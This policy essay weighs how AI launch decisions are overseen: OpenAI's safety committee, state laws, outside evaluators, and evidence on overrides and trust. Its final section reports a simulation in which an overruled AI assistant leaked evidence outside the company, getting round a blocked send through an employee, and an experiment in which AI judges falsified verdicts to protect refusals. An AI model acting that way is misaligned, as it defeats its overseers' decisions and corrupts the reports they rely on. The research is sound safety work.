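The rule about profits is less strict than it looks. A director may not argue for a launch because it would bring in $5 billion, but may argue that humanity will be safer if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals. Both arguments support the launch, and a court would find it hard to tell which one persuaded the board.

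### Has the committee used its power?

Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that criticised the restructuring. He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

Kolter's account is the best evidence that any of these laws or agreements has affected a release, though he was describing his own committee's work. OpenAI has not explained which models he meant or what worried the committee. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays they could easily accept. It is also unclear whether either request came after the 2025 agreement.

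There is no public evidence that the committee has blocked a release outright. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained the decision. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* does not mention the committee.

The committee's role in the events before the Hugging Face break-in is also unknown. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by the company's agents to a security test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed within a week. The committee's remit includes how OpenAI develops models, so it could have asked for a halt if someone had told it. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone did. OpenAI later said that the committee would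 oversee the investigation.

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and the group found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the corporation. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the corporation's board. OpenAI had promised to appoint, within a year, a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, but ten months later it had not done so. The two directors it had added joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

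These criticisms come from opponents of the restructuring, but OpenAI could easily answer most of them by publishing the contract that defines the committee's approval right and a list of the committee's requests for delay. Without the contract, outsiders cannot tell which decisions count as "safety and security". At present, an executive who launched a model over the committee's objection would risk a lawsuit only if the objection reached an attorney general.

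### States and courts

Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a company's penalties depend on what it has promised. A company that violates its own safety framework can be fined up to $1 million. This fine can deter a release only if the framework forbids it, and the amount is small compared with what a flagship model can earn.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code. The group Not For Private Gain considers it a watered-down version of the *Preparedness Framework*, and says it omits the duty to stop developing a Critical model and mostly leaves out models that only OpenAI's staff use. The *Preparedness Framework* also commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while the newer document says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input".

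If only the newer framework is legally binding, OpenAI's leaders could break the stricter promises in the older one without risking a fine. However, a court might hold them to the older one too, because the newer framework refers to it on some points.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it had knowingly released unsafe products. In September he asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop the company from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). The injunction would give an outside body more control over OpenAI's work than SB 53 gives anyone, but it would delay harmless products as well as dangerous ones.

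The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would let the secretary of homeland security shut down a model after certain incidents. The bill was still in committee in early September (The Next Web, 2026). It would not help evaluators who find a danger before anything has gone wrong. It would also give the decision to another political appointee, who could use the power against a company the government disliked.

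### Letting outsiders in

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down and submit their models to outside evaluation, and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Both companies pledged to host "embedded" evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines them as independent experts with employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

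Such access could reveal dangers that a short test misses. OpenAI employees noticed in May that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but did not understand what it meant. An outsider with no launch to prepare and no other job might have taken it more seriously. Embedded evaluators would also know when leaders had rejected their advice, which would make that advice harder to suppress.

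But the evaluators' access gives them no power over a release. The AI Office plans a workshop on embedded evaluation for January 2027. Its non-exhaustive list of questions covers who should qualify as an evaluator, whether evaluators should see training data and incident records, and when a company may redact or delay their reports. The list does not include whether an evaluator's objection should delay a launch.

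Whistleblower protection has the same limit. An employee who reports that executives ignored a failed test may give the Commission or an attorney general the evidence they need, but cannot stop the release on their own. Such a disclosure is most useful when the authority that receives it can act quickly.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. President Trump dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and described worries that AI could endanger humanity as a "hoax", according to CBS News.

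### Should a failed test block a release?

All these arrangements require someone to intervene in a launch that is already under way. That person usually knows less than the company, learns of the danger later and has to justify intervening. A binding gate would put the burden on the company instead. A model that failed a specified test would stay unreleased until the company fixed the problem or persuaded someone with no stake in the launch to allow it. If the gate applied to every developer, it would also weaken the argument that a cautious company only loses business to its rivals.

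The original version of New York's RAISE bill was more general and would have banned the release of unreasonably risky models. Leaders would still have had to judge which risks were reasonable, as they already do. A chief executive who wants to launch will consider the risk reasonable, and a court might have to decide afterwards whether she was right. A release rule tied to a particular test result is easier to enforce, but it covers only the dangers that somebody thought to test for.

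The main objection to letting a failed test block a release is that the tests are not good enough. With only ten simulated attacks, as in Heron's case, a strict cut-off would stop many harmless models and deprive people of useful products, while a lenient one would let many dangerous models through and give people false confidence.

False confidence is the more worrying of the two. A company that has passed an official gate may stop looking for problems, and its customers may assume the government has vouched for the model. Ziosi and colleagues make a similar point about safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. They note that safety cases work best for mature technologies with well-understood risks and cannot rule out unknown dangers.

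David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, thinks companies should manage safety risks themselves, and other opponents fear that restrictions would help China overtake the United States. People who don't share these views may still worry about a government veto, because the administration that could use it removed the head of its own testing centre after four days and forced Fable 5 offline without telling Anthropic what to fix.

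These are good objections to a permanent veto, but they are much weaker against a temporary one. Suppose that one success in ten attacks delayed Heron for two weeks while the evaluators ran a hundred more, enough to make either mistake very unlikely. This rule would also delay 40 per cent of harmless models by two weeks, which seems acceptable when a model might help criminals break into hospitals.

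OpenAI's committee already does something similar when it asks for more data before its final review. A law could make the delay automatic and require whoever lifts it to publish their reasons. The company's leaders could still challenge the result, but only before the launch and with better evidence.

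## What overrides do to the credibility and use of evaluations

A failed test can delay a launch only if developers still hand over their models and evaluators still report failures. Critics say that overrides make both less likely, but most of their claims rest on a few cases or on argument alone. The controlled measurements come instead from surveys about COVID-19 vaccines and experiments with AI systems that grade other models. In the surveys, signs of political pressure made people less willing to accept an approved vaccine. In the experiments, some systems changed their verdicts because of how people would use those verdicts.

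In the table, "measured" means researchers compared outcomes with and without the supposed cause. "Documented" means the effect occurred in at least one known case, and "argued" means there is a plausible reason to expect the effect but no clear example.

| Claimed effect | Grade | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders lose findings | Documented | Purchases that buyers would have made differently with the findings |
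| Companies or agencies rewrite thresholds to fit decisions | Documented, with motives in doubt | Dates of test results and of proposed rule changes |
| Evaluators leave | Documented | Staff turnover before and after an override |
| Evaluators soften their reports | Argued for people, measured for some AI judges | Drafts to compare with final reports |
| Developers share less | Argued, with some recent cases against it | A count of models and bad results shared each year |
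| The public trusts later clearances less | Argued; a related effect measured for vaccines | An experiment that describes an override, then a later clearance |
| Evaluations justify decisions already taken | Documented | Dates of findings and decisions |

### Lost findings and rewritten thresholds

Outsiders have lost access to findings since the White House told CAISI to stop publishing, but nobody has measured the effects. To do so, researchers would have to find agencies that bought a model after the halt and would have chosen a different one if they had seen CAISI's assessment.

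A company can also withhold part of a report from the public while showing it to an outside reviewer. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR a version that included five passages it had removed from the public one. This is much better than giving a reviewer only the public text, because METR could judge whether the missing passages mattered, though readers of the public version have to rely on METR's judgment.

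An executive who overrides a threshold has a motive to rewrite it, because the next model will probably fail it too. The FDA's switch to an easier standard for aducanumab looks like such a rewrite. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause training is harder to interpret, because no public evidence shows that a failed test or an override came before it.

Companies also have honest reasons to revise their thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues say the field has no stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so quickly, so a threshold from two years ago may measure the wrong thing. If a company recorded when it received each test result and when someone first proposed each rule change, outsiders could check whether changes tend to follow bad results.

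### Evaluators who leave or soften their reports

Three FDA advisers resigned after the agency approved aducanumab, and some of them publicly gave that decision as their reason, so theirs are the clearest examples of people leaving over an override. Matthew Johnson's departure from the Pentagon is weaker evidence, since only unnamed people linked it to his concerns about safety. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the US testing centre has lost staff too, but the centre is small and has no permanent director, so staff could have left for many reasons.

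Resignations draw attention to an override, but they can also make the next one unnecessary. Suppose a committee of eleven votes seven to four against a product, the agency approves it anyway, and three of the seven resign in protest. If the remaining members vote the same way on a similar product, the result is four to four, and the agency can approve it without overriding a majority.

Softened reports would do more damage than resignations because nobody would notice the softening. An evaluator who has seen a director lose his job after four days might describe a serious weakness as "an area for further work", and a reader could not tell this from an honest report of a minor weakness. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI stops OpenAI from deleting a finding just because it is unfavourable, but it cannot stop an evaluator from leaving one out. No known study has examined whether human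 evaluators of AI soften or omit findings after an override.

### Whether developers share less

The government forced Fable 5 offline after Amazon reported a jailbreak, so developers could reasonably conclude that openness is dangerous. Analysts cited by Hindustan Times had already expected the June executive order to complicate release plans for companies that feared security officials would call their models risky.

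Preparing material for an outside reviewer, however, later exposed a bad result that Anthropic's own search had missed. On 30 July, the company disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with the outside reviewer, METR, its staff noticed a set that the scan had missed. Anthropic searched these too and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

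UK AISI also reported openly on 4 August that Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people during a test. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was analysing that incident along with its own.

These disclosures are encouraging, but they don't show what a developer would do with a bad result just before a launch. The owners of the systems Claude had entered might have discovered the break-ins themselves, so staying silent would have been risky. But a failed internal test has no outside victim who might report it.

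An earlier exercise was also an easy test of openness. Anthropic (2025) had an internal team and METR review its report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4, and published both reviews. But Anthropic had already determined that the model was below the relevant threshold, so the report was "not currently load-bearing" under its safety policy. A harsh review would have embarrassed Anthropic but would not have required it to withdraw anything.

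### Reviews that come after the decision

Microsoft's safety board approved the Bing trial in India only after it had begun, and the Pentagon wrote its memo on Anthropic after the government had taken most of its actions against the company. Neither case involved a falsified test result.

A review done after launch can still be honest, and it may find a fault that someone then fixes. But acting on a doubt at that point means withdrawing a product from its users and admitting a mistake, so executives will probably demand much stronger evidence than they would have before launch.

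### When a disputed override improves the tests

Some disputes have led to better rules. After releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to test for flattery and to let testers' impressions block a launch. The argument over Fable 5 produced two proposals for scoring how severe a jailbreak is. In both cases people could see what had gone wrong, whereas a private override gives nobody outside the company a reason to propose a better test.

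A record without any overrides isn't necessarily a good sign either. Suppose one company's safety group reviews twenty models and recommends releasing all of them, and the chief executive always agrees. At another company, the safety group recommends delaying five of twenty models, and the chief executive overrules it twice. Although the second company has overridden 10 per cent of its group's recommendations, it is the only one where evaluators have delayed any launches.

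Evaluators do sometimes give advice that is difficult to follow. In 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally, and Anthropic later released a different version. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has formally requested two delays, according to its chair. Anyone who counts overrides should also count recommendations like these, because leaders have little reason to override advisers who never ask for anything difficult.

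### What the vaccine experiments measured

Yale researchers came closest to measuring how suspected political interference affects trust in an expert approval. In September 2020, they asked roughly 5,000 American adults to imagine that the FDA had approved a COVID-19 vaccine. They randomly varied whether the approval came a week before that year's election, a week after it, or in mid-December.

According to *Politics affect public buy-in on COVID-19 vaccine, study shows* (Cummings, 2020), approving a COVID-19 vaccine before the election rather than a week after lowered people's willingness to get vaccinated within three months by 4.2 percentage points. This 14 per cent reduction implies a fall from about 30 per cent to about 26 per cent. Willingness fell by 8.2 points among Democrats, who had more reason to suspect President Trump of rushing the vaccine.

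The election is a better explanation than a belief that earlier approval meant less testing, especially given the larger effect among Democrats. The two weeks between the October and November dates made a difference of 4.2 points, whereas the five weeks between the November and December dates added only 1.7. If people had cared only about the time available for testing, the longer gap should have mattered more.

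A second experiment kept the approval date the same but varied the statements respondents saw from Trump, the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi and Anthony Fauci, a government expert on infectious diseases. Fauci's endorsement made people 14.1 points more willing to take the vaccine than Trump's did. This comparison cannot show whether Fauci reassured people or Trump put them off.

*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of Trump's and Fauci's endorsements separately by including respondents who saw no endorsement. In the October 2020 experiment, with 14,946 respondents, Trump's endorsement lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 9.2 points and Fauci's raised it by 5.5. The gap is 14.7 points, close to the Yale figure, and most of it came from Trump's endorsement. On these numbers, keeping a polarising politician away from an approval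 would have done more for trust than adding a respected scientist.

In *Factors Associated With US Adults’ Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*, Kreps, Prasad and colleagues (2020) compared such political effects with the effect of product quality. They showed 1,971 adults pairs of imaginary vaccines with randomly varied features and asked which one, if either, they would choose. People were 9 percentage points more likely to choose a vaccine recommended by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention than one recommended by Trump. Raising the vaccine's effectiveness from 50 to 90 per cent added 16 points, so changing the endorser had more than half the effect of that improvement.

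The approval procedure also mattered, though estimates of its effect vary widely. Kreps and colleagues found that people were 3 points less likely to choose a vaccine with emergency authorisation than one with full approval. *How Does the Vaccine Approval Procedure Affect Covid-19 Vaccination Intentions?* found that a more thorough procedure raised intentions by 13 points compared with an emergency one.

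These experiments measured what people said they would do. University of Utah's *How FDA approval affected vaccine uptake* (2022) reports that the FDA's full approval of Pfizer's vaccine in August 2021 did not sway unvaccinated Americans. Many of the people whom a more thorough approval might have persuaded had probably been vaccinated by then. Still, a shift of a few points in a survey may correspond to very little change in behaviour.

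The timing of the research also limits how widely its results apply. *The role of non–COVID-specific and COVID-specific factors in predicting a shift*, a panel study in five US states, found that vaccination intentions were lowest in September and October 2020. *Assessing WHO's influence*, based on another experiment from late 2020, warns that endorsements may have less effect when a product is familiar. Baxter-King and colleagues found that by April 2021, endorsements from Presidents Obama and Biden put off unvaccinated people in both parties.

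None of these researchers told people that a politician had overruled the experts, or asked whether people would trust the next vaccine less. They measured how a hint of political influence affected people's views of one product, so their results don't establish that overrides make the public distrust later clearances.

### Whom Americans trust to judge AI safety

Americans strongly favour independent tests of AI. In a Gallup survey, 72 per cent said independent experts should conduct safety tests. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), by the polling company Verasight, reports a survey of 1,690 adults in June 2026, days after the government forced Fable 5 offline. In that survey, 89 per cent wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before release, and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results.

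Two groups that campaign for stricter AI rules found similar attitudes. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 65 per cent of voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models, while 22 per cent preferred voluntary review. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, people ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations above the companies.

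People can easily support "independent experts" when nobody has to say who the experts are or who pays them. Just Capital, which studies corporate behaviour, found no consensus on who should monitor AI safety. One in five people were unsure, and only 18 per cent chose a coalition of AI companies.

Survey results differ on whether people trust the government more than companies. Fathom (2025), an AI governance group, found that 56 per cent trusted independent experts to govern AI, 50 per cent trusted technology companies and 35 per cent trusted the federal government. But when Verasight asked who was better placed to judge whether a model was safe, 30 per cent chose the government and 14 per cent chose Anthropic. The results may differ because the questions did, since people can trust technology companies in general and still doubt one company's judgement of its own product.

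In Verasight's survey, 56 per cent of respondents said they did not know enough about the dispute between Anthropic and the government to have an opinion, even though it was the year's most prominent override dispute and was in the news at the time. Verasight's headline that Americans trust the government "twice as much" as Anthropic is therefore based on the views of the other 44 per cent.

Party affiliation also matters here, though each party's views are still shifting. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Democrats were more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal of the earlier pattern. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a similar reversal between late 2024 and August 2026, when confidence that AI will act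 in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans. Overall confidence barely changed, so the average alone would have hidden the shift.

Overrides probably affect trust in the same direction for AI as for vaccines. If a politician visibly pushes a model through its safety review, the politician's opponents will probably trust the approval less. Average trust may not show this if supporters trust the approval more. However, people may distinguish between the government and whoever is running it. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans wanted the government to have the final say in safety disputes with AI companies, although Trump was president.

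The size of the effect in the vaccine surveys does not carry over to AI. A vaccine goes into a person's own body, and everyone surveyed knew what the pandemic was. Most people never decide whether to accept a particular AI model, because an employer or app developer has chosen it for them. The trust of corporate buyers and government agencies may matter most for AI, and none of these surveys sampled them.

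Researchers could test the claim by telling some people that evaluators had cleared a model before its release, and others that a minister had released it against the evaluators' advice. Everyone would then read that the same evaluators had cleared a second model, and say whether they trusted that clearance. Lower trust among the people told about the override would show that it had damaged trust in a later clearance.

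### Evaluators that are themselves AI systems

Developers increasingly use AI models to test and grade other models. In July 2026, researchers from Anthropic, UK AISI and other organisations described a simulation in which a fictional chief executive overruled a model in this kind of role, and the model did not accept his decision.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 the role of assistant to a fictional safety team at Anthropic. The company was about to publish a reassuring safety result for its next model, but the assistant found an older test that had gone much worse. It told the staff responsible, then wrote to the chief executive. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'This is AI out of control'* (2026) reports that the chief executive, a fictional version of Dario Amodei, replied that he had reviewed the evidence and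 "decided to proceed".

The assistant said it respected his decision, but after the imaginary launch it tried to send the evidence to outside reviewers. When the system blocked this, it gave the evidence to a junior employee and helped her raise the matter with researchers at other companies. None of the characters had suggested going outside the company.

Many people would praise a human evaluator for doing this, and the assistant's concern was justified within the story. But Lynch asked the Bureau who would be accountable for the leak, since nobody had told the model to do it. Unlike a human whistleblower, a model that misreads the evidence can't explain its actions to a court or face the consequences of its mistake, and copies of it may make the same mistake at every company that uses it.

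One transcript is weak evidence of how models usually behave. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and chose the clearest example. When they ran the scenario 20 times on each of 13 models, the models themselves sent confidential information outside without permission in only 9 of the 260 runs. This count excludes cases where a model helped a person do so, because the researchers could not score them reliably.

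Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told the Bureau that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome, and that Anthropic has an incentive to present AI as dangerous. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team saying an earlier blackmail simulation was meant to give policymakers results that were "visceral enough to land with people". This is a good reason not to treat a vivid scenario as a forecast, but it doesn't make the transcripts false.

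Another experiment by Lynch and colleagues is more worrying for anyone who wants models to evaluate other models. They gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with mass surveillance, and asked whether the model had followed its instructions. The correct answer was always no, but the researchers varied what they told the judges about how the company would use the answer.

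| AI judge | Wrong when a correct answer would train models not to refuse | Wrong when the stated consequence was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

The transcripts were the same in both conditions, so the stated consequence must have changed the verdicts. In some cases the judge wrote in its reasoning that the model had refused, then gave the wrong answer to protect the refusal. GPT-5.5 was wrong only 11.1 per cent of the time when a correct answer would discourage refusals. But the researchers chose subjects that Claude models care about, so other companies' models might do worse on different subjects.

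An AI judge that changes its verdict is harder to deal with than one that leaks. The fictional chief executive at least knew that the assistant disagreed with him. If a model secretly changes a fail to a pass, or a pass to a fail, leaders never see the original finding, so they cannot dispute or override it. The danger is greater when a company's models grade one another, because the judge may share the values that led the other model to misbehave.

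When Lynch and colleagues defined the two answers more strictly, Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 85.6 to 6.7 per cent, though the model then usually refused to give a verdict. An open refusal is much more useful than a false answer because a person can take over the case. Letting judges decline under the original instructions also reduced errors, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still answered wrongly 26.7 per cent of the time.

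Companies could use the same method to check an AI evaluator before relying on it for a release. They could give it identical test results many times, saying in half of the trials that a fail would delay the launch and in the other half that a fail would have no effect. If its verdicts differed between the two halves, people would have to grade the results themselves.
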